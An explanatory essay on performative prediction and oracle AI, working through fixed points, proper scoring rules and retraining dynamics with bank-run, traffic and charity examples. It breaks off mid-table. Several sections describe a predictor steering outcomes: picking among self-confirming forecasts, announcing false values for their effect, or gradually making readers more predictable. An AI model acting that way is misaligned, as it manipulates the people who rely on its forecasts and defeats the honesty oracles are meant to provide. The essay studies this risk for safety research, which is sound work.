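# Would an AI predictor that influences its own outcomes manipulate the world or settle into existing equilibria?

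## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative prediction is a forecast whose announcement changes the probability of the thing it forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that move market prices and election forecasts that change turnout. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. AI safety researchers have more recently taken an interest, because one proposal for keeping a very capable AI system harmless is to let it only make predictions. If people act on those predictions, however, the system can still affect the world. It is an open question whether it would settle into a self-confirming pattern already possible in its surroundings or choose its predictions to make the world easier to predict.

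### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A newspaper has an AI system that forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers look at the forecast when they decide whether to take their money out. If the paper announces a run with probability $p$, the true probability becomes

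$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The reaction function $f$ takes the announced probability of the run and returns its probability once people have read the announcement and reacted to it. If the announced probability is 0.3, the true probability is 0.246, so the forecast was a little too high. If it is 0.8, the true probability is 0.821, so the forecast was a little too low. If it is 0.1, the true probability is also 0.1. A prediction that is correct once announced, so that $f(p) = p$, is a fixed point of the reaction function. This bank's fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

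A graph shows why there can be several fixed points. Its horizontal axis is the announced probability and its vertical axis is the resulting probability. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so there is a fixed point wherever the curve of $f$ meets that line. The bank's curve starts slightly above the diagonal, at 0.081 when the newspaper announces 0. It crosses below the diagonal at 0.1, back above it at 0.6, and below it again at 0.9, ending at 0.946 when the newspaper announces a certain run. The curve can cross several times if there is a stretch in which readers amplify the announcement. Around 0.6, one extra percentage point in the newspaper adds about 1.2 points to the real risk. If an extra point in the newspaper always moved the real risk by at most some fixed fraction of a point, the curve could meet the diagonal only once.

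Other forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that people's reactions make them less likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which sends drivers to it and fills it up. Suppose the chance of a jam is $f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, where $p$ is the announced chance. The actual chance is then 0.2 if the service announces a certain jam, 0.8 if it announces a clear road, and 0.5 if it announces 0.5. So a correct forecast can exist even when people react against forecasts. There is only one here, because a continuous curve that falls across the square crosses the rising diagonal, where the actual chance equals the announced one, exactly once.

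The slope depends on who reads the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models a crowd of "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. There can be several fixed points only if some readers act as trackers over at least part of the range of forecasts.

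### Scoring a forecaster

Anyone who wants honest forecasts, from a person or a machine, needs some way to reward them. A scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster points once the outcome is in. The rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two rules turn up constantly. If $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that in fact occurred, they are

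$$S_{\log} = \log p_i, \qquad S_{\text{quad}} = 2p_i - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The logarithmic rule matters here for a practical reason that Oesterheld and colleagues point out: with its sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models. The quadratic rule is equivalent to the Brier score, a common yardstick for probability forecasts.

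To see that the rules work, let the readers ignore the newspaper. The reaction function is then constant; say the run has probability 0.3 whatever the paper prints. The expected scores, with natural logarithms, are these:

| Announced probability of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

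Under both rules, the forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting honestly. The expected quadratic score is $0.58 - 2(p - 0.3)^2$, so it falls with the square of the error in either direction. The squares subtracted in the quadratic rule create this incentive. If the newspaper had instead used $p_i$, the probability given to the actual outcome, as the score, the expected score would have been $0.7 - 0.4p$, and the forecaster would have done best by announcing that a run was impossible.

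When readers react to a forecast, it is less obvious what "honest" should mean, because the forecaster's belief about the run depends on what it announces. Oesterheld and colleagues count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it given that it has made it. Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that an honest report scores best. The researchers prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are reaction functions under which the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists.

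### The argument over public forecasts

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast invalid. Morgenstern thought this problem was peculiar to the social world; a weather forecast, for example, does not change the weather.

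In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief that provokes behaviour that makes it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, Merton's illustration was a run on a fictitious bank and the main application was racial discrimination; Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" is a later name for much the same idea. A fixed point is a broader concept. When the newspaper announces 0.1 and the bank has a quiet year, the forecast is also a fixed point, though few people would call it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

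Two replies to the sceptics appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. In their example of a commodity market, the announced price affects the price suppliers expect, and suppliers act on that expectation, so the actual price is a function of the announced one. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one correct public prediction exists if the outcome is a continuous function of the prediction and stays within bounds.

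For a single probability, the proof needs only school calculus. The gap $f(p) - p$ cannot be negative when the announcement is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it cannot be positive when the announcement is 1, because no probability is above 1. If the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero at some $p$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil, which cannot get from the left edge of the square to the right edge without touching the diagonal unless it leaves the paper. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to forecasts over many outcomes at once. The argument doesn't require readers to go along with the forecast, and three decades later Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct prediction.

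According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth's 1961 work on rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations agree with the outcomes they help to produce, built on the 1954 proofs. But the proofs have limits, the first being that they require people's reactions to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose every driver on a road switches at the same threshold, so that the chance of a jam is 0.9 if the service announces anything below 0.5 and 0.1 if it announces 0.5 or more. The curve jumps over the diagonal, and no announcement is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Richard Henshel's 1995 view that continuous reactions are unrealistic in social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. That seems too strong for large crowds, where thresholds differ from person to person and the jumps average out, but it is a fair worry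 wherever a few big actors respond to the same trigger.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. Even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

In the 1954 model, finding the correct forecast requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster ever discovering it. Perdomo has since removed much of this difficulty by changing what counts as correct. The forecaster may randomise, and its forecasts have to be calibrated, so that the event follows on about 30 per cent of the occasions when it announces 30 per cent. Under that standard, an algorithm can learn good forecasts from observed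 reactions alone, even if the reaction function is discontinuous, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations. On the road with the shared threshold, the service could toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. Jams would then occur on half of all days, so a forecast of "about a half" would be right on average but nearly useless to a driver. Perdomo proves more generally that perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes in cases where a forecaster that shaped the outcomes would have been more accurate.

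The most important gap for what follows, though, is that proving a fixed point exists doesn't show which one a forecaster will reach. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the newspaper has at least one correct forecast. It has three, and the theorem doesn't determine whether the paper will end up at 0.1, where the bank probably survives, or at 0.9, where it probably fails. The paper would have an excellent forecasting record in either case.

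### Oracles and the dispute about them

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions or makes predictions and takes no actions of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues credit the design to works including a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A capable system that pursues goals in the world may pursue the wrong ones, and people may be unable to stop it. An oracle would leave every action to the people who read its answers and would still be useful for many purposes. According to Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, the hope behind current versions of the idea, such as the "Scientist AI" programme of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is that a system that only reports what it believes should have no way to acquire a drive to reshape the world. Proper scoring rules look like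 the natural way to train an oracle because they are supposed to reward only accuracy.

As the bank example shows, an oracle's answers affect the world, and its score depends on how the world turns out. People who accept both points still disagree about what follows from them.

One side expects the oracle to settle into an existing equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues describe how this could happen in a system trained purely on historical data, which may never learn to consider the effects of its own predictions. The system just tries to match its prediction to its model of the world, but a good model takes that prediction into account. The prediction and the model's output therefore keep changing until they agree, which can happen only at a fixed point. The fixed point it reaches depends on accidents such as where the process began. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system like this would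 probably be safer than one that maximises its score over the outcomes it can bring about, because its reports are honest and it does not select the fixed point for any purpose.

The other side expects steering, which means choosing a prediction for its effect on the outcome and not only for its accuracy. The term comes from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who observe that a forecaster can improve either by learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, or by steering the world towards a state that is easier to fit. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper has been correctly announcing a 0.6 probability of a run, for an expected quadratic score of 0.52, and considers switching to 0.9. If the probability of a run stayed at 0.6, the switch would lower the expected score to 0.34. But announcing 0.9 raises the probability of a run to 0.9, which brings the expected score to 0.82. The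 learning part of the change is therefore a loss of 0.18, and the steering part is a gain of 0.48. A system has no reason to switch if its training and reasoning account only for the loss, but it will switch if they account for both, and there will probably be a bank run.

The two sides agree almost entirely on the mathematics. They disagree mainly about whether anything in the predictor's training, or in the way it reasons, makes it take into account how its forecast affects the outcome.

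Heitzig makes an argument that is awkward for both camps. Heitzig sees the problem as an oracle's discretion over which answer to give, not its influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by the answer. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true if announced, and so would 0.8, though precariously. An oracle that gives only correct answers still has to choose one of the three, and the founder's question offers no basis for the choice.

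"Manipulation" is too coarse a word for what people fear here. At least four behaviours need separate treatment, and the newspaper's AI could show any of them:

- Drifting to a fixed point. The system corrects each forecast in light of what happened after the previous one, and after enough rounds it sits at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started. At no stage does it compare one future with another.
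- Picking among fixed points. The system works out that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true and announces one of them for a reason of its own, for instance that a lopsided forecast scores better than a middling one when both are correct.
- Announcing a false value because of its effect. The system announces a certain run, knowing that the announcement will make the run 94.6 per cent likely, because it does better in that world than in the ones where it would have been telling the truth.
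- Accepting error now for predictability later. The system puts out a badly wrong forecast this month, the depositors leave for good, and every later forecast about the bank is trivially right. The reaction function cannot represent this, because it treats each announcement afresh; it takes a world with a memory, and a system that cares about more than the current score. Heitzig, citing work by David Krueger and colleagues from 2020, mentions a taste for more predictable worlds as one of the hidden goals that an oracle's discretion might let in.

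A track record can reveal that a predictor is announcing false values, because outcomes will differ systematically from its forecasts. It can't distinguish drifting from picking, because in both cases the paper prints 0.9 and a run follows nine times in ten. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at how the system arrived at the number, or restart it from a different forecast and see whether it ends up in the same place. The track record also doesn't show whether the outcome was good, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly accurate, but the bank is likely to survive only when the forecast is 0.1.

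## What retraining on past outcomes leads to

Suppose the newspaper's system announces a 0.8 probability of a bank run, and a run follows. A developer who trains the system on that record compares 0.8 with what happened and adjusts the system so that it would have given a somewhat higher number. If the bank survives, the developer adjusts the system toward a lower number instead. In both cases the record contains one forecast and one outcome, but not what the depositors would have done if the newspaper had printed 0.3.

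The best reason to expect that a predictor will only reinforce equilibria comes from supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that come with the right answer. Each update moves the output towards the observed outcome, and the update's size and direction don't depend on how a different output would have changed that outcome. In reinforcement learning, a system tries outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned a high score, including any that earned it by changing the world. Abram Demski, whose 2019 story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic prompted much discussion of this question among AI safety researchers, made the same distinction in follow-up notes. He considered the key property to be that the predictor learns what it should have output, and that each update brings it closer to a system that would have given that output.

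### The bank, round after round

The simplest version of this process is to retrain from scratch. The newspaper publishes a forecast, records what happens at many banks like this one, fits the best forecast to those records, publishes that, and starts again. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast that best fits outcomes with probability $q$ is $q$ itself. So, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, retraining applies the reaction function over and over:

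$$p_{t+1} = f(p_t).$$

The bank's reaction function gives these forecasts from two different starting points:

| Round | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.759 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.880 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

If a forecast is slightly off a fixed point, the next one will be off by roughly the slope of $f$ at that point times as much. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so each round removes about 60 per cent of the remaining gap. At 0.9 it is 0.64, and each round removes about 36 per cent. At 0.6 it is 1.225, so each round makes the gap about 22 per cent larger. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would reproduce itself, but the slightest disturbance moves the newspaper's later forecasts away from it. Forecasts that start below 0.6 lead to 0.1, and those that start above it lead to 0.9. These two ranges are the basins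 of attraction of the two stable fixed points.

Retraining has no general tendency towards predictable outcomes, even though here it abandons 0.6 for a more lopsided forecast. Suppose instead that the reaction function is $f(p) = p + p(p - 0.5)(p - 1)$, which describes readers who react a little against lopsided forecasts. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster at 0 or 1 earns the highest possible score, and one at 0.5 earns the lowest of the three. But only 0.5 is stable. Retraining from 0.2 gives 0.248, then 0.295, and keeps climbing towards 0.5, where the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. The expected score falls along the way, but this doesn't affect the retraining.

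Chance can also move a system from one basin to another. Suppose the newspaper follows only ten similar banks and prints last year's share of runs as this year's forecast. If each bank has a 0.9 risk of a run, there is about a 1 in 600 chance that five or fewer suffer one, which would move the next forecast into the lower basin. If each has a 0.1 risk, there is only about a 1 in 110,000 chance that seven or more suffer a run, which would move the forecast into the upper basin. Over a long enough period, the forecast would probably spend most of its time near 0.1 because that equilibrium is harder to leave. In this example, it also happens to be the better equilibrium for depositors.

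### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles down for predictive models in general. Instead of a single probability there is now a list of model parameters, $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest expected loss $\ell$ on the data produced by the previous model:

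$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

The theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with constant $\gamma$. Its graph is a bowl that curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is $\gamma$.
- The loss is smooth, with constant $\beta$. If a data point moves a certain distance, the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ times that distance.
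- The world's response is limited, with constant $\varepsilon$: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far.

In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formulation, retraining converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. This means the world must respond weakly to changes in the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. The proof shows that retraining any two models brings them closer together. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, write the factor by which this distance shrinks as $\rho = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges whenever $\rho < 1$.

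For a newspaper that publishes one probability and minimises squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is the steepest slope of the reaction function. The condition then requires the slope to stay below 1 in absolute value. The slope of the bank's curve reaches 1.245 at a published probability near 0.53, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the newspaper could end up at either of two probabilities.

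Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the condition holds. A coin comes up heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $X$ is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a coin with $X = 1$ would come up heads 70 per cent of the time without any influence from the prediction. A developer who fits the model to such coins gets $\theta = 0.2$, deploys it, finds heads 74 per cent of the time, keeps retraining, and ends up at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The model then correctly predicts 75 per cent. Even in this mild case, retraining doesn't return the coin to 70 per cent. It leads to an equilibrium that depends on the predictor's influence, so "existing" is a slightly misleading word for it.

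If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. On the earlier road where all drivers switch at the same threshold, a jam has probability 0.9 if the service announces less than 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise. A service that retrains each month will alternate between announcing 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Smoothing out the threshold doesn't necessarily help. For example, the probability of a jam might stay at 0.9 for announcements up to 0.4, fall in a straight line to 0.1 at 0.6, and stay there. There is now a correct forecast, 0.5, but the slope at that point is −4. A service that starts at 0.51 next announces 0.46, then 0.66, then 0.1, and from there alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. Its forecasts are then badly wrong every month, even though each retraining fits the latest data perfectly.

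Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise finds no guarantee without all three. Real systems often fail to meet them. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover large language models. Farina and Perdomo regard the condition on the world's response as plainly false in many applications, because people often act on thresholds, as when a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed number. When the response is strong but continuous, a stable model must exist, but they cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one can be PPAD-hard. That makes it as hard as computing equilibria in games, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. This difficulty arises with many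 parameters, not with a single probability, but it makes plain retraining unlikely to reliably find a stable model whenever one exists.

The case for drift therefore rests on two claims. The stronger one is that retraining doesn't compare possible futures, which follows from how the update works, whatever the world is like. The other is that retraining reaches an equilibrium, but this depends on the world, and in some ordinary situations it doesn't happen.

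### Smaller steps, regret and markets

Developers rarely refit a large model from scratch. They adjust it a little at a time by gradient descent, changing each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the newspaper's expected score, counting everything that its forecast affects, is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p, f(p)) = 4\,(f(p) - p) + (4p - 2)\,f'(p).$$

The first term compares the forecast with what happens. The second measures how a change in the forecast would change the outcome, and how much the forecaster would gain from that. Training on observed outcomes uses only the first, because the developer's software treats a recorded outcome as a constant. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a stop-gradient objective, after the command that tells machine-learning software to treat a quantity as constant.

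At the fixed point 0.1, the first term is zero, so training leaves the forecast unchanged. The missing second term is −0.64 there, so a procedure that included it would push the forecast below 0.1, where it would no longer be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the scoring rule is sufficiently curved, any forecast at which the first term is zero is a fixed point. They also prove that small training steps lead to a nearby fixed point if the reaction function is shallow enough around that point.

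Small steps can succeed where full retraining fails. If the traffic service moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest observed frequency each month, its forecast on the smoothed road goes from 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.748, and eventually settles at 0.5. Whether the service reaches that equilibrium in practice depends on the step size. For the bank, small steps lead more slowly to the same two end points as before, and 0.6 remains unstable however small the steps are. According to Demski's notes, steps that are too small only slow training when the data is fixed. When each forecast affects the next batch of data, however, a gradient step relies on the future resembling the recent past, and it may make the forecasts worse.

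The argument also applies only to training that adjusts parameters in small steps. A commenter on the post *predictors as agents* pointed out that an algorithm that tries many random parameter settings and keeps the best performer would favour self-fulfilling predictions, while a gradient-based one wouldn't necessarily.

Minimizing regret can also lead a forecaster to fixed points. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's score and a benchmark score, and a no-regret forecaster's average regret per round shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues use as their benchmark the score for reporting the true probability that each published forecast produced, without foreknowledge of the outcome. Under mild continuity conditions, they show that a forecaster has no regret exactly when its average error $\lvert f(p_t) - p_t\rvert$ goes to zero. Such a forecaster may still jump between fixed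 points, like a newspaper that prints 0.1 one month and 0.9 the next.

This result depends on Oesterheld and colleagues scoring the benchmark on the outcomes that the newspaper's own forecasts brought about. If they instead scored it on the outcomes that the benchmark's forecasts would have brought about, a no-regret newspaper would have to find the forecast whose consequences gave it the best score, and its honesty would no longer be guaranteed. "No-regret learning" can therefore describe either a system that drifts into an equilibrium or one that chooses forecasts for their effects on outcomes.

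Farina and Perdomo use a weaker benchmark, the best single model, and their result holds for any reaction, including sudden jumps. If a developer runs any no-regret algorithm against that benchmark and picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generated. On the road with the shared threshold, a service built this way would behave much like the one that tosses a coin between 0.49 and 0.51. No constant forecast would have beaten it, but it would be no more useful to a driver than the coin toss.

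Even when convergence is certain, the number of deployments it takes is a practical obstacle. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give a method that needs roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the remaining error, and show that in the worst case no method can do much better when high accuracy is the goal. Plain retraining has no such guarantee. With monthly retraining, the newspaper that started at 0.7 would still be printing 0.88 after ten months, and an observer who checked in the meantime would find forecasts that were always a little too low and a bank that kept getting riskier.

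Prediction markets also nearly reach a fixed point, by spreading the influence over many people. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast, the market's forecast is the average weighted by capital, the public reacts to that average, and each trader earns a proper score. A trader with a fraction $w$ of the capital can move the outcome only a little. Under the quadratic rule, if nobody can gain by changing their own forecast, the trader's report differs from the true probability by $w\,f'(\hat p)\,(p - \tfrac12)$, where $\hat p$ is the market's forecast and $p$ is the trader's. In a market standing near 0.9 on the bank, someone with 1 per cent of the capital would misreport by about a quarter of a percentage point. If every trader is that small, the market is close to a fixed point. This may not hold if there are large traders, who may gain by misreporting to move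 the outcome. The market's forecast can then be wrong even though the small traders' forecasts are accurate. The model also doesn't determine which fixed point the market will settle on.

Oesterheld and colleagues bring these cases together in a two-player game. The forecaster chooses a forecast and scores well when it matches the other player's number. The other player scores well when that number matches the probability that the forecast produces. If they move at the same time, neither can gain by changing only their own choice if and only if the forecast is a fixed point. If the forecaster moves first and the other player responds, the forecaster will choose whatever forecast leads to the highest score, true or not. Training on recorded outcomes works like simultaneous play because it never credits a forecast for its effect on the outcome.

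### The predictor and its reader as one system

Demski doubted that most learning algorithms choose a fixed point in any sense. A few do, such as logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, which finds fixed points by exhaustive search and requires an enormous amount of computation. An ordinary learner might cycle or wander indefinitely. He compared this to fashion, where publicity kept the business necktie standard for decades but ends other trends, because a fashion statement stops working once everyone makes it. He stressed that he was very unsure about all of this.

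His other point is harder to fit into the reassuring picture. In the comments on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a post arguing that a prediction machine need not have any special awareness of itself, Demski imagined someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and who tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. At first the machine predicts them as it would anyone else, and their behaviour becomes slightly more regular as a result. The machine then learns these regularities, especially which predictions worked best as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they carry out an optimisation that makes the person more predictable, though neither is trying to do so. Demski added that if the machine partly anticipated this process, more of the convergence would happen inside its own computation and less in the outside world.

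Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical model in the same comments that shows how little it takes. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't know that its predictions have any effect. It assumes that B has some constant frequency, estimates that frequency from the record, and predicts A or B at random in the same proportion. If it predicts B in a fraction $b$ of cases, B will happen in a fraction

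$$0.01\,(1 - b) + b = 0.01 + 0.99\,b,$$

which is always more than $b$ unless $b$ is already 1. The machine therefore ends up predicting B every time, and B happens every time.

A machine built to maximise its accuracy would also end up here, since B is the slightly more reliable prediction. Kosoy's machine isn't built to do that, but it gets there because each prediction of A has a small chance of adding a B to the record, while a prediction of B never produces an A. If the machine refits to each round's outcomes, the process is slow, with the gap to 1 shrinking by 1 per cent per round and taking 69 rounds to halve. The loop satisfies the theorem's condition and converges, with a slope of 0.99 and a single stable fixed point, but A still disappears.

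Retraining favours predictability in Kosoy's example, but not in general. The crowd that drifts to 0.5 is a counterexample, in which the machine publishes its probabilities instead of drawing a prediction at random from them. This difference matters for AI systems because a language model usually does draw its output at random from the probabilities it has learned. If readers carry out some outputs more reliably than others, and the developer trains the next model on what readers did, the more reliable outputs will become more common, which may be harmless or harmful depending on what they are.

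### Correct forecasts far from the starting point

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a self-confirming forecast need not resemble what would have happened without it. In his example, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give, then replaces the cheque with one for a pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, since he cannot give less, and the charity gets nothing. If he adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The result would be the same if the adjustment were a penny, and the amount on the original cheque has no influence on it. If the donor could give far more or impose a fine, the only accurate prediction would be correspondingly more extreme.

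Even if the standard of accuracy is lowered so that any prediction within a pound counts as correct, the original cheque still has no bearing on how much the charity will give, because every amount from zero to two million pounds qualifies.

The donor's reaction has a slope of exactly 1, because he follows the prediction pound for pound apart from his small adjustment. Suppose he follows it less closely and writes

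$$f(P) = 1{,}000{,}000 + s\,(P - 1{,}000{,}000) - 1,$$

where $s$ is a number below 1. The correct prediction is then $1/(1-s)$ pounds below the million. At $s = 0.9$ the charity loses £10, at $s = 0.999$ it loses £1,000, and at $s = 0.999999$ it loses everything. The coin example follows the same formula. Deploying the first model moves the frequency of heads by 4 percentage points, and dividing that by $1 - 0.2$ gives the full 5. In general, when the slope stays between −1 and 1, the correct public forecast lies no further from the undisturbed outcome than the first disturbance divided by one minus the steepest slope. So the same quantity that decides whether retraining converges also limits how far it can carry the world. A world that barely reacts to forecasts is safe in both respects, and Armstrong's example works because his donor reacts as strongly as possible without amplifying.

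Armstrong himself thought that such donors were rare, because large donations usually come from a process that involves several people and a definite purpose, and forecasts don't affect them much. He also thought that where forecasts do fulfil themselves, as in politics, the situation could often have gone either way without them. He therefore expected the correct public prediction of a familiar quantity to be fairly close to what would have happened without it.

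He was more worried about forecasts that suggest something new to do. In his examples, the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks a very capable AI system to predict next year's profit. If it answers zero, she may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the answer correct. If it answers £10 million, she may search her projects for the one gamble that could earn that much, put all her money into it, and succeed because of the extra funding. In the most exotic example, the digits of the predicted profit spell the start of "superintelligence" when converted into letters. The owner takes this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which earns her exactly the predicted sum.

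These examples involve only a number. An answer in ordinary language can contain a plan, a warning or a threat, any of which can make its own prediction come true. The single probability for the bank had three correct values, but a written report on the bank's future could be correct in a vast number of ways, including many that nobody would have thought of without reading it. For such reports, the picture of a curve crossing a diagonal no longer gives any idea of how many fixed points there are or where they lie.

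Retraining won't necessarily find the strange self-confirming predictions. It starts from ordinary forecasts and makes small corrections, and Armstrong accepted that a simple predictor with a long history of standard forecasts was unlikely to suddenly find a highly manipulative one. He feared a gradual path, in which readers adjust their behaviour a little even to standard forecasts, the system learns which of those are most self-confirming, and over time it gets better at influencing people. Kosoy's model supports one step of this path, because in it a machine with no knowledge of its influence moves towards the more self-confirming of two predictions, A and B. It doesn't support the next step, in which the machine comes up with a new kind of prediction, because A and B were both available from the start.

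"Merely reinforcing", then, is a claim about why a predictor gives the forecast it does. A predictor that learns only by correcting itself against recorded outcomes doesn't choose a forecast for its effects, and if it settles on one published probability, that probability will be accurate. This doesn't imply that the predictor will settle, or that the resulting world will be desirable or close to the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a system that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable one. That is sensible, but someone must know the reaction function well enough to check both conditions. A single fixed point isn't enough, since it can be undesirable, as in the charity example. For the bank, which has two stable outcomes, whoever sets the first forecast determines which one the system reaches. Starting at 0.59 would lead to a different outcome from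 starting at 0.61, even though the system would learn only from recorded outcomes in both cases.

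## What a predictor gains by influencing the outcome

Now suppose the newspaper's system accounts for its own influence. For each number it could print, it calculates how likely a run would then be, and it prints the number with the highest expected score, $S(p, f(p))$. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively optimal. Whether real training would produce such a system is a separate question. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the system exists and knows the reaction function, and they work out what it would report.

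### Predictability and error

They start from a result of the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, who showed in 2007 that all proper scoring rules share one form. For a single probability it is

$$S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)\,(q - p),$$

where $p$ is the announced probability, $q$ is the actual one, $G$ is a convex function (its graph bends upwards) and $g$ is the slope of $G$. If the forecast is correct, then $q = p$ and the expected score is simply $G(p)$. If it is wrong, the expected score lies on the straight line that touches the graph of $G$ at $p$. A convex graph never dips below such a line, so a forecaster who can't change $q$ does best by announcing $q$.

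Under the quadratic rule, $G(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 1 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and falls to 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Its slope, $g(p) = 4p - 2$, is how many more points the forecaster gets if there is a run than if there isn't. A forecaster that has announced 0.9 gets 1.6 points more if there is a run, and one that has announced 0.1 gets 1.6 points more if there isn't. Each has a stake in the outcome, but this does no harm as long as the forecaster can't affect the bank.

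The quadratic score can also be written as

$$S(p, q) = G(q) - 2\,(p - q)^2.$$

Here $G(q)$ measures how predictable the event is, regardless of the forecast, and the other term is a penalty for error. Retraining optimises only the penalty. A maximiser can also raise $G(q)$ by pushing the event towards certainty, and it will accept some error if doing so raises its expected score. Every other proper scoring rule splits in the same way, with its own $G$ and penalty.

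### The best announcement for the bank

These are the quadratic scores for the bank's three correct forecasts and for the best announcement at each end of the range:

| Announced | Actual | Predictability $G(q)$ | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
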